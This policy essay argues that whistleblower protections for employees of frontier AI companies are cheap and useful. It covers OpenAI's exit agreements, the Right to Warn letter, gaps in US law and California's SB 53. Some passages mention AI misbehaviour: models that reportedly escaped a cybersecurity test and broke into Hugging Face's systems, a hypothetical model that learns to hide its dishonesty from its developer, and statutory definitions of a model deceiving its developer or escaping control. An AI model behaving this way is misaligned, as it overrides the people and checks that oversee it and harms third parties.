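# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees: the case for a low-cost policy

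## Why do AI company employees need whistleblower protections?

Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger to a recipient the law names, usually a government agency or someone inside the company. Supporters of extending these protections at AI companies argue that employees there learn of serious dangers before outsiders do, and that protecting those who speak up informs the government at little cost to the companies. American law has mostly protected people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI employees is legal.

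A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Their staff test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A government could learn the results through safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration or incident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the United States had made almost none of these mandatory as of mid-2025. As a result, the people who built or tested a model were often the only ones who knew what was wrong with it. They also had the most to lose from retaliation, which means firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing a worker for making a report.

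### The OpenAI exit agreements

The issue became public in May 2024 through a dispute over a contract that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign. The contract included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a worker to reveal company information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former worker to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, saw the contract. According to her account, excerpted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024), the ban on criticism lasted for life, and anyone who signed the NDA broke it merely by acknowledging that it existed. The ban covered derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to the text in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the web forum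 LessWrong.

OpenAI's leverage was vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned as part of their pay. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide, which left little time to find a lawyer. After one man declined the first version and sought legal advice, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it.

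Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, and refused to sign the agreement. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He put the equity at stake at about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that finds legal and expert help for AI insiders, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. It also cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Signers couldn't disclose the agreement itself, so almost nobody outside the company knew it existed.

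OpenAI backed down within a week of the terms becoming public. Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. On 23 May the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and to release former staff from it, except where the clause was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo never lost the money he had risked, but he could not have known he would keep it when he refused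 to sign.

OpenAI's retreat covered only criticism, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the promise of confidentiality he had made when he joined. The retreat was also voluntary. As Bullock and Arnold observe, the law had not changed, so OpenAI and any other AI company could still propose the same terms restricting criticism. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that its standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

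### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

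The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems that outsiders do not, have weak duties to share it with governments, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They made four requests of the companies:

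- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous process, verifiably so, for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets;
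- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request went beyond what whistleblower law normally protects, since it covered confidential material and disclosure to the public. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

The signatories addressed all four of the letter's requests to companies, but they also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these deal with illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Lawmakers took up that claim.

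### Where the law stopped

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. No general federal statute forbids private employers from dismissing whistleblowers. Congress has instead legislated one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* sets out. Railroad workers have their own statute, as do workers in food processing and transport. Employees in general are protected from dismissal if they complain to the workplace safety regulator. Securities law protects people who report certain kinds of financial misconduct, but neither it nor the other laws listed here were written for someone who thinks an AI model is dangerous.

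The Whistleblower Protection Act has a rule that would suit AI company employees, but it covers only federal employees. It protects those who reasonably believe that a disclosure is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", without their having to show that anyone broke a law.

That leaves state law, above all in California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is a strong statute of its type. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company, and it bars employers from adopting policies against such reports. But the report must concern a violation. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, after a little manipulation by the user, gives very effective help to someone trying to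 make a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester tells the government. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 does not apply and the company may fire the tester.

A few states protect more than reports of violations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, name New York as the exception, but Illinois also protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Neither statute gives much protection to a researcher in San Francisco.

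The gap may be smaller than it looks, because American criminal law is broad and a company that behaves recklessly will often have broken some law. People who advise whistleblowers also told Transformer for its late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that protections for reporting financial irregularities might cover AI workers who can frame their concerns to fit. But employees have to judge whether conduct is illegal before they report it. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. An enterprising prosecutor might make charges stick after a disaster, but until then nobody can say with confidence whether the conduct is illegal, or whether the law would protect an employee who reported it.

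A real case of roughly this kind followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

As a fallback, judge-made law in many states bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. But even a good lawyer often cannot predict whether a given warning qualifies for this protection, because that depends on the state, the court and the facts.

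California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, an AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to AI companies.

### What secrecy law and NDAs add

Whistleblowers need protection from lawsuits as well as from dismissal. Much of what an AI safety tester knows is a trade secret, information that has commercial value because the company keeps it secret, and a person who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating "a suspected violation of law". Like section 1102.5, it therefore doesn't protect people who report a danger that they don't suspect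 is illegal. The tester in the bioweapon example could lose the job and then be sued for damages.

Companies have a real interest in keeping some information secret. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could hire one well-placed employee and collect the secrets with impunity, and a public warning could teach hostile governments or criminals how to reproduce a dangerous ability. These are reasons for having employees report confidentially to a named recipient, but not for making protection depend on whether somebody has broken a law.

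An NDA turns this general duty of secrecy into a personal promise, often a much broader one. American courts normally hold adults to the contracts they sign, though they sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. An employee deciding whether to report can't count on that, and has to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against a far richer opponent, which could take years to win. An NDA that no court would enforce can therefore still keep people quiet. LawAI adds that this can happen unintentionally, when a company's lawyers draft broadly to be on the safe side.

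Securities law is an exception. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, brings cases against companies whose NDAs restrict employees' freedom to report to it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers worried about AI risk had to use this route. They filed a complaint alleging that the company's NDAs broke SEC rules. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, but the SEC has not publicly disclosed any action.

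### What the companies promised

OpenAI replied to the "Right to Warn" letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April 2024. In October 2024, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which it expanded in January 2026. The policy sets out how employees can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation against those who do, and states that they may report to government agencies such as the SEC.

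Transformer found OpenAI's policy general, with few specific guarantees. It also noted that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, the same people who would have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI objects that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It also objects that OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps lawyers' confidential work for a client out of court, to withhold its internal investigation from an employee who sues.

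AIWI has campaigned for every frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy and then, as a second step, data on how often employees use the internal channels and what happens when they do. As of January 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full policy. Anthropic had shared details and committed to publishing the rest. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, though AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name it.

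The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has scored them on whether they say publicly that their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop employees from blowing the whistle on safety. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7 each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. The scores measure companies' public statements, which may differ from how they treat employees.

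How AI companies treat people is harder to establish, as two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 showed. In January, the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", as Landymore reported on the news site Futurism.

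On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had posted publicly about AI safety. Korbak said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers warned OpenAI's oversight bodies in a letter that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

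Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) wrote in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and had then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three are campaigners, and OpenAI may have evidence that it has not released. But under a company policy, the employer that fired the worker also decides whether the firing was retaliation. Under a statute, a court or an agency decides instead, and it can demand the evidence.

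Even so, a statute modeled on section 1102.5 would probably not have helped these three. They say they were doing assigned work and were not reporting a crime, and METR is a private nonprofit, neither a government agency nor part of the company. The law would protect that kind of contact only if lawmakers added outside evaluators to the list of people employees may report to.

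## Why can opponents of AI regulation support these protections?

Opponents of AI regulation mostly object to rules that dictate how companies build their models or that delay releases. A ban on retaliation does neither, and Bullock and Arnold base much of their case for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on that difference.

### Low cost, high value

A company complies with a bill of this kind by not punishing current or former employees who lawfully report to the government. It doesn't have to file anything, follow prescribed safety practices or complete a procedure before it sells a product. Bullock and Arnold think it "highly unlikely" that such a restriction could ever significantly hinder innovation.

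Bullock and Arnold expect these protections to give the government information it would not otherwise get. In mid-2025 they saw little chance that the United States would soon require safety tests or outside audits. If nobody else will tell the government about a dangerous model, protecting an employee who might is very valuable.

That prediction has held up only in part. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly audits of the largest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026) by independent third parties (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Washington has moved more slowly. In September, Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By 4 December,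 though, three bills before Congress would have let a new regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article also reports that the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, and that government approval before release is already, in effect, the administration's approach.

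So the government now has, or will soon have, sources other than employees. But Bullock and Arnold expected insiders to remain a key source however good the others became, and OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law helps show why. The law would include pre-release testing, annual outside audits and whistleblower protection. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the company would still write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. The auditor would check whether the company followed the framework, but not whether the public report was complete. An employee who knows what the company left out could tell the government.

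*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), an AIWI guide for legislators, cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. However, this compares whistleblowers with companies' own auditors, not with the independent auditors that Illinois now requires.

### Dean Ball's bet

Bullock and Arnold name two free-market commentators who reacted favourably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53: Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Casado's reaction is striking because his firm loudly opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The firm later backed a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Bullock and Arnold don't say what Casado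 liked about the bills, but Ball has explained his reasons at length.

Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a regulation sceptic". He worries that early rules are hard to undo, so a government that acts before it understands the problem could lock in the kind of future it wanted to avoid. He makes an exception for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, because he thinks they would help in almost any future.

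Ball had opposed SB 1047, and Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, disagreed with him about the bill. Weeks after the veto, they set out their common ground in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted companies to tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and to publish their reasons for believing that the models won't cause a catastrophe. They also wanted whistleblower protections, to hold companies to the law and to their own commitments. They judged that SB 1047's whistleblower provisions had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal" and proposed them as the starting point for a new law.

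When Ball and Kokotajlo discussed the proposal on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball said he did not want the law to protect employees who publish their company's intellectual property. But he also thought that employees often can't back up a warning without revealing some of it. He proposed that they report privately to a government body, such as the Justice Department or the AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body. Kokotajlo agreed, and favoured an anonymous government hotline.

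The protection Ball described on the podcast was against lawsuits. Kokotajlo said it didn't matter much if companies could still fire whistleblowers, because many employees would report a danger only if the law allowed it. The California and federal bills also forbid companies from firing them.

Nathan Labenz, the host, asked whether companies would respond by getting rid of anyone likely to blow the whistle. Ball found this harder to answer. He guessed that about 250 people really matter at the leading companies, that many of them have enough integrity to speak up, and that the companies can't do without them. "But it's a bet," he said. Kokotajlo conceded that companies might still push out or sideline every potential whistleblower, but he supported the protections anyway. Even if Ball is right, his reasoning applies only to people a company can't do without, and a junior tester, who lacks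 that leverage, depends much more on the statute.

Ball was lukewarm about SB 53 as a whole. In September 2025 he told Transformer that it would not settle most Americans' worries about AI, but "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

In June 2026 Ball joined OpenAI to lead a team working on its frontier AI policy and internal governance, as he announced in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He was still worried about delay. In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted that month, he argued that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn back what a model cost, and that every week of delay shortens that time. This is an objection to licensing and slow pre-release tests, but not to a ban on retaliation, which wouldn't delay a release. Such a ban would apply to Ball's new employer, but he had backed whistleblower protections well before he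 took the job.

### What the protections could cost

The claim that these protections cost little is weakest for bills that do more than ban retaliation, such as SB 53. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control published as California's legislature prepared for its final vote, called the bill's whistleblower provisions "easily abused". The writer, who admits to not being a labour lawyer, makes two objections.

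The first is that the bill creates a "layoff shield". An employee who claims retaliation can ask a court for an injunction blocking the dismissal while the case continues. SB 53 requires only "reasonable cause" for this, and the company cannot have the order suspended while it appeals. The post predicts that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file claims about vaguely defined dangers, such as "loss of control" of a model, and block their dismissal for months with hardly any evidence. Companies would then pay to settle weak claims.

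This probably overstates how easily an employee could win such an order. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough. A judge would also want some reason to connect the report with the dismissal. The post suggests, among other fixes, requiring initial evidence of that connection, which would discourage abuse and place little burden on a genuine whistleblower.

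The post's suggestion to require a bond, or to make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, is harder to accept because either would deter people with good claims who can't risk paying an AI company's lawyers. Ganz and Koch want employees to recover their fees if they win and owe nothing if they lose. They also defend the fast injunctions that the post attacks. Many AI workers are not US citizens and can lose their right to stay in the country if they lose their job, which makes it difficult to pursue a claim.

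But some of Ganz and Koch's recommendations would strengthen the post's objection. They want the law to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who saw a layoff coming would then have a good reason to file a report first. Ganz and Koch also want fines set as a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. There are arguments for each of these measures, but the whole package would not be cheap for companies, and Bullock and Arnold's argument about cost does not cover it.

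The post's other objection concerns SB 53's requirement that large developers set up an internal reporting channel and brief their boards on it every quarter. Lawyers suing the company over something else could demand these records to show that the directors knew of a problem. The post argues that companies would therefore write them defensively and safety would not improve. It proposes extending attorney-client privilege to the reports and summaries, and shielding the summaries from everyone except regulators.

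The incentive to write defensively is real, but if directors knew of a serious danger and ignored it, a court should be able to find out. Broad secrecy would also hurt whistleblowers who need the records for their own lawsuits. A narrower rule could keep the records from unrelated litigants while leaving them open to regulators and the whistleblower.

Neither objection applies to a ban on retaliation alone, which doesn't require an internal reporting channel or board briefings. The post says SB 53 as a whole is not worth its costs for companies of any size, but it advises legislators to keep the whistleblower protections, with adjustments.

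The companies themselves treated the provisions as at least somewhat burdensome. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes bargaining with industry in the last weeks before SB 53 passed, and a final text that makes it hard for employees to qualify for protection.

Even a bare ban could expose trade secrets if it protected every disclosure. The federal bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not protect someone who went to the press or a watchdog group, and probably not someone who reported a highly speculative future harm. These limits are close to what Ball asked for. Ganz and Koch, who want broad protections in most other respects, also advise against covering public disclosure, because American law has no precedent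 for it. Some of the burden then moves to the government, which has to keep the secrets it receives safe.

A company could also respond by telling fewer of its own staff what it is doing. When Labenz raised this, Ball replied that AI companies were already restricting internal access to information for cybersecurity, so he was less concerned about what a new law would add. He hoped that publishing more technical documents would partly compensate by letting outsiders comment. If he is wrong, the protections would lose some value, because employees can't report dangers the company has kept from them.

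### What past whistleblowers show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people report wrongdoing and what holds them back. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes per case on interviews, news reports and academic sources, and filled in 58 fields on the person, organisation, wrongdoing and motives. Where information was missing, they give a range from the share of cases in which something was certainly true to the share in which it could have been.

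At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, which supports the claim that insiders see wrongdoing first. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats.

A ban on retaliation would address only part of what discouraged these people. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 12, and social pressure in at least 14. A researcher who is sure of keeping her job may still stay silent if she expects the government to ignore her or her colleagues to shun her.

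The study doesn't show how many more people would report if the law protected them. It covers only people who reported successfully, with no comparison group of people who stayed silent or weren't believed. The sample is also small and mostly American, and the cases were on the lists because they were famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits. They think the selection for fame explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity (two of whom were later identified), since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, and they still recommend anonymous reporting.

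Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers, although at least 87% of those in the sample seemed to have moral motives and only 27% seemed to have financial ones. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure is weak evidence of how payments would affect whistleblowing. Beri and Baker instead base their recommendation on experiments, economic theory and the record of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips.

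Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, an average of about $5 million each. They cite this as evidence that insiders are a valuable source of information even in a heavily regulated industry. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker.

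The SEC's results are weak evidence for a ban on retaliation alone, though, because securities law also offers large rewards and sends tips to an agency that can investigate and fine companies. Such rewards would also be hard to copy for the dangers that most worry AI employees. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so it would have nothing to pay them from if the company had broken no law.

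The SEC's experience also shows that handling tips requires staff. Critics whom Beri and Baker cite call its whistleblower office severely understaffed, with 30 to 50 employees for tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but its staff would need to understand the technology. Taxpayers would pay for that staff, so the policy's total cost is higher than its cost to companies.

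### Can whistleblowers stand in for regulation?

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, worries that legislators will treat these protections as a substitute for rules. When she wrote *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), senators had just proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, while other members of Congress were trying to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Investors had put more than $100 billion into building AI products fast, and Alexander thought it unfair, and potentially dangerous, to expect individual employees to resist that pressure alone. She supports the protections and testified for a similar bill in Colorado, but she wants them together with regulation.

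Bullock and Arnold can agree with most of this, since they never claim that whistleblowers are enough. The remaining worry is that legislators may feel they have done enough once they pass an easy measure like this one. SB 53 gave some grounds for that worry. Legislators dropped independent audits from the bill shortly before it passed, and Transformer concluded that catching a company that broke its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

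Events since then suggest the opposite. Illinois has required audits, and bills much stronger than a ban on retaliation are before Congress. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Whistleblower protections have not visibly slowed these efforts, though Beri and Baker warn that companies could cite a very generous reward programme to argue against audits.

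It is harder to agree on what should happen after an employee makes a report. On the podcast, Kokotajlo imagined a company that catches its model being dishonest and penalises every instance it finds until it finds no more. The penalties may have made the model honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty. An employee who thinks the company should stop could tell the government, but an official would need the expertise to judge the report and some power to intervene. Ganz and Koch call an agency with that power as important as the protections. Ball would rather see private institutions develop to manage AI risks, much as insurance did for shipping. He and supporters of regulation can agree that the employee should be free to make the report, but not on how much power the official who receives it should have.

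## What does California's SB 53 protect, and what was cut from it?

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI companies when they report a danger that involves no violation of the law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not protect such reports. SB 53 began as little more than a whistleblower bill, grew into a transparency law, and lost several of its protections in the weeks before it passed.

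### How the bill came about

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required outside audits. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. But he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, and he asked a working group of experts to recommend how. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

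Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group had finished, as Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* recounts. The new bill's only two provisions protected whistleblowers and set up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the April version, under which employees could report a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. They could also report false statements about how the company managed such risks.

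The committee had received no opposition by its deadline, and the full Senate later passed the bill 37–0. This is some evidence that a bill mostly about whistleblowers can win wide support. However, Wiener had said he was waiting for the working group's report, so industry lobbyists may have been saving their effort for a bigger bill.

Three organisations sponsored SB 53, which in California means that they worked with its author and campaigned for it. Two work on AI safety, the advocacy group Secure AI Project and the youth-led group Encode. The third, Economic Security California Action, focused on CalCompute. In a joint letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, the sponsors and their allies argued that an anonymous internal channel would let a company learn of a danger and fix it without government involvement, and that employees would go to the government if the company failed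 to act. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the bill would turn a growing industry practice into a requirement. The Secure AI Project continued to support the bill after Wiener expanded it and after he cut it back.

The working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It observed that a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, and create a clear risk, without breaking any law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports, perhaps including any made in good faith.

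In July Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the report. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo yearly outside audits. The whistleblower protections now covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from warning the authorities.

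Trade groups now opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. By September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations were objecting specifically to the whistleblower provisions. In a letter, they argued that existing law was enough, that AI should not have its own standard, and that people would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The last point has some merit, since researchers do disagree about which experiments are risky. But they also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health. The Act covers reports of fraud and securities violations, so it would not help someone reporting a dangerous model.

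### Who may report what

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee of these companies may report a violation of SB 53. The protection comes from section 1102.5, so the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. SB 53 makes more conduct illegal, which expands what employees can report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as the law's major success. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading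 statements about catastrophic risk.

This largely solves the problem that the working group described. A large developer that releases a model in breach of its own published framework has now broken California law, and an engineer or a salesperson who reports it has the same protection as a safety researcher. It also helps in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case of a company that publicly misdescribes its test results, because an employee could report the false statement without showing that the model itself was illegal.

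A smaller group, whom the law calls covered employees, may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. According to the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, if this causes injury or damage to property;
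- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what covered employees can report. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person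 did it.

A covered employee can take such a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. SB 53 does not protect warnings to the press or the public.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, and any employee can report a violation whether or not it has hurt anyone. San Francisco Public Press reported that, except for predictions of mass catastrophe, the protections apply only after somebody has been hurt. This misreads the law, which uses critical safety incidents to define who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

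If the tester in LawAI's bioweapon example is an employee on the safety team, SB 53 now bars the company from firing her for telling the attorney general. The law probably doesn't protect her if she does the same work as a contractor.

SB 53 might not have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. An AI system attacking another company on its own fits the conduct listed in the definition. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might not cause that.

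### The internal channel and the courts

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

An employee may use this channel on a good-faith belief, a lower standard than the reasonable cause SB 53 requires for a retaliation claim. LawAI points out that someone who reports honestly but on thin evidence has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates. The company could often identify them, because few people may know about a given problem, and the law does not explicitly forbid it to try. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower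 law* reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, would prefer the good-faith standard throughout because employees would find it simpler. That would close the gap in protection, but it would also protect more mistaken reports. LawAI considers "reasonable cause" friendly to whistleblowers, and California already uses it for reports of lawbreaking.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about why it acted. She can also ask for an early injunction, and the judge must consider whether refusing one would deter her colleagues from reporting. An injunction does not stop the company from disciplining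 her for unrelated conduct, which partly answers the objection that employees could use the law to block layoffs.

SB 53 is less clear about what an employee who wins her case would receive. FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 provides for legal fees and injunctions but doesn't mention back pay or damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects long court fights over the omission. LawAI thinks existing labour law already entitles the employee to damages. LawAI's reading seems better, because section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those in other laws, but she might have to litigate the point before being paid.

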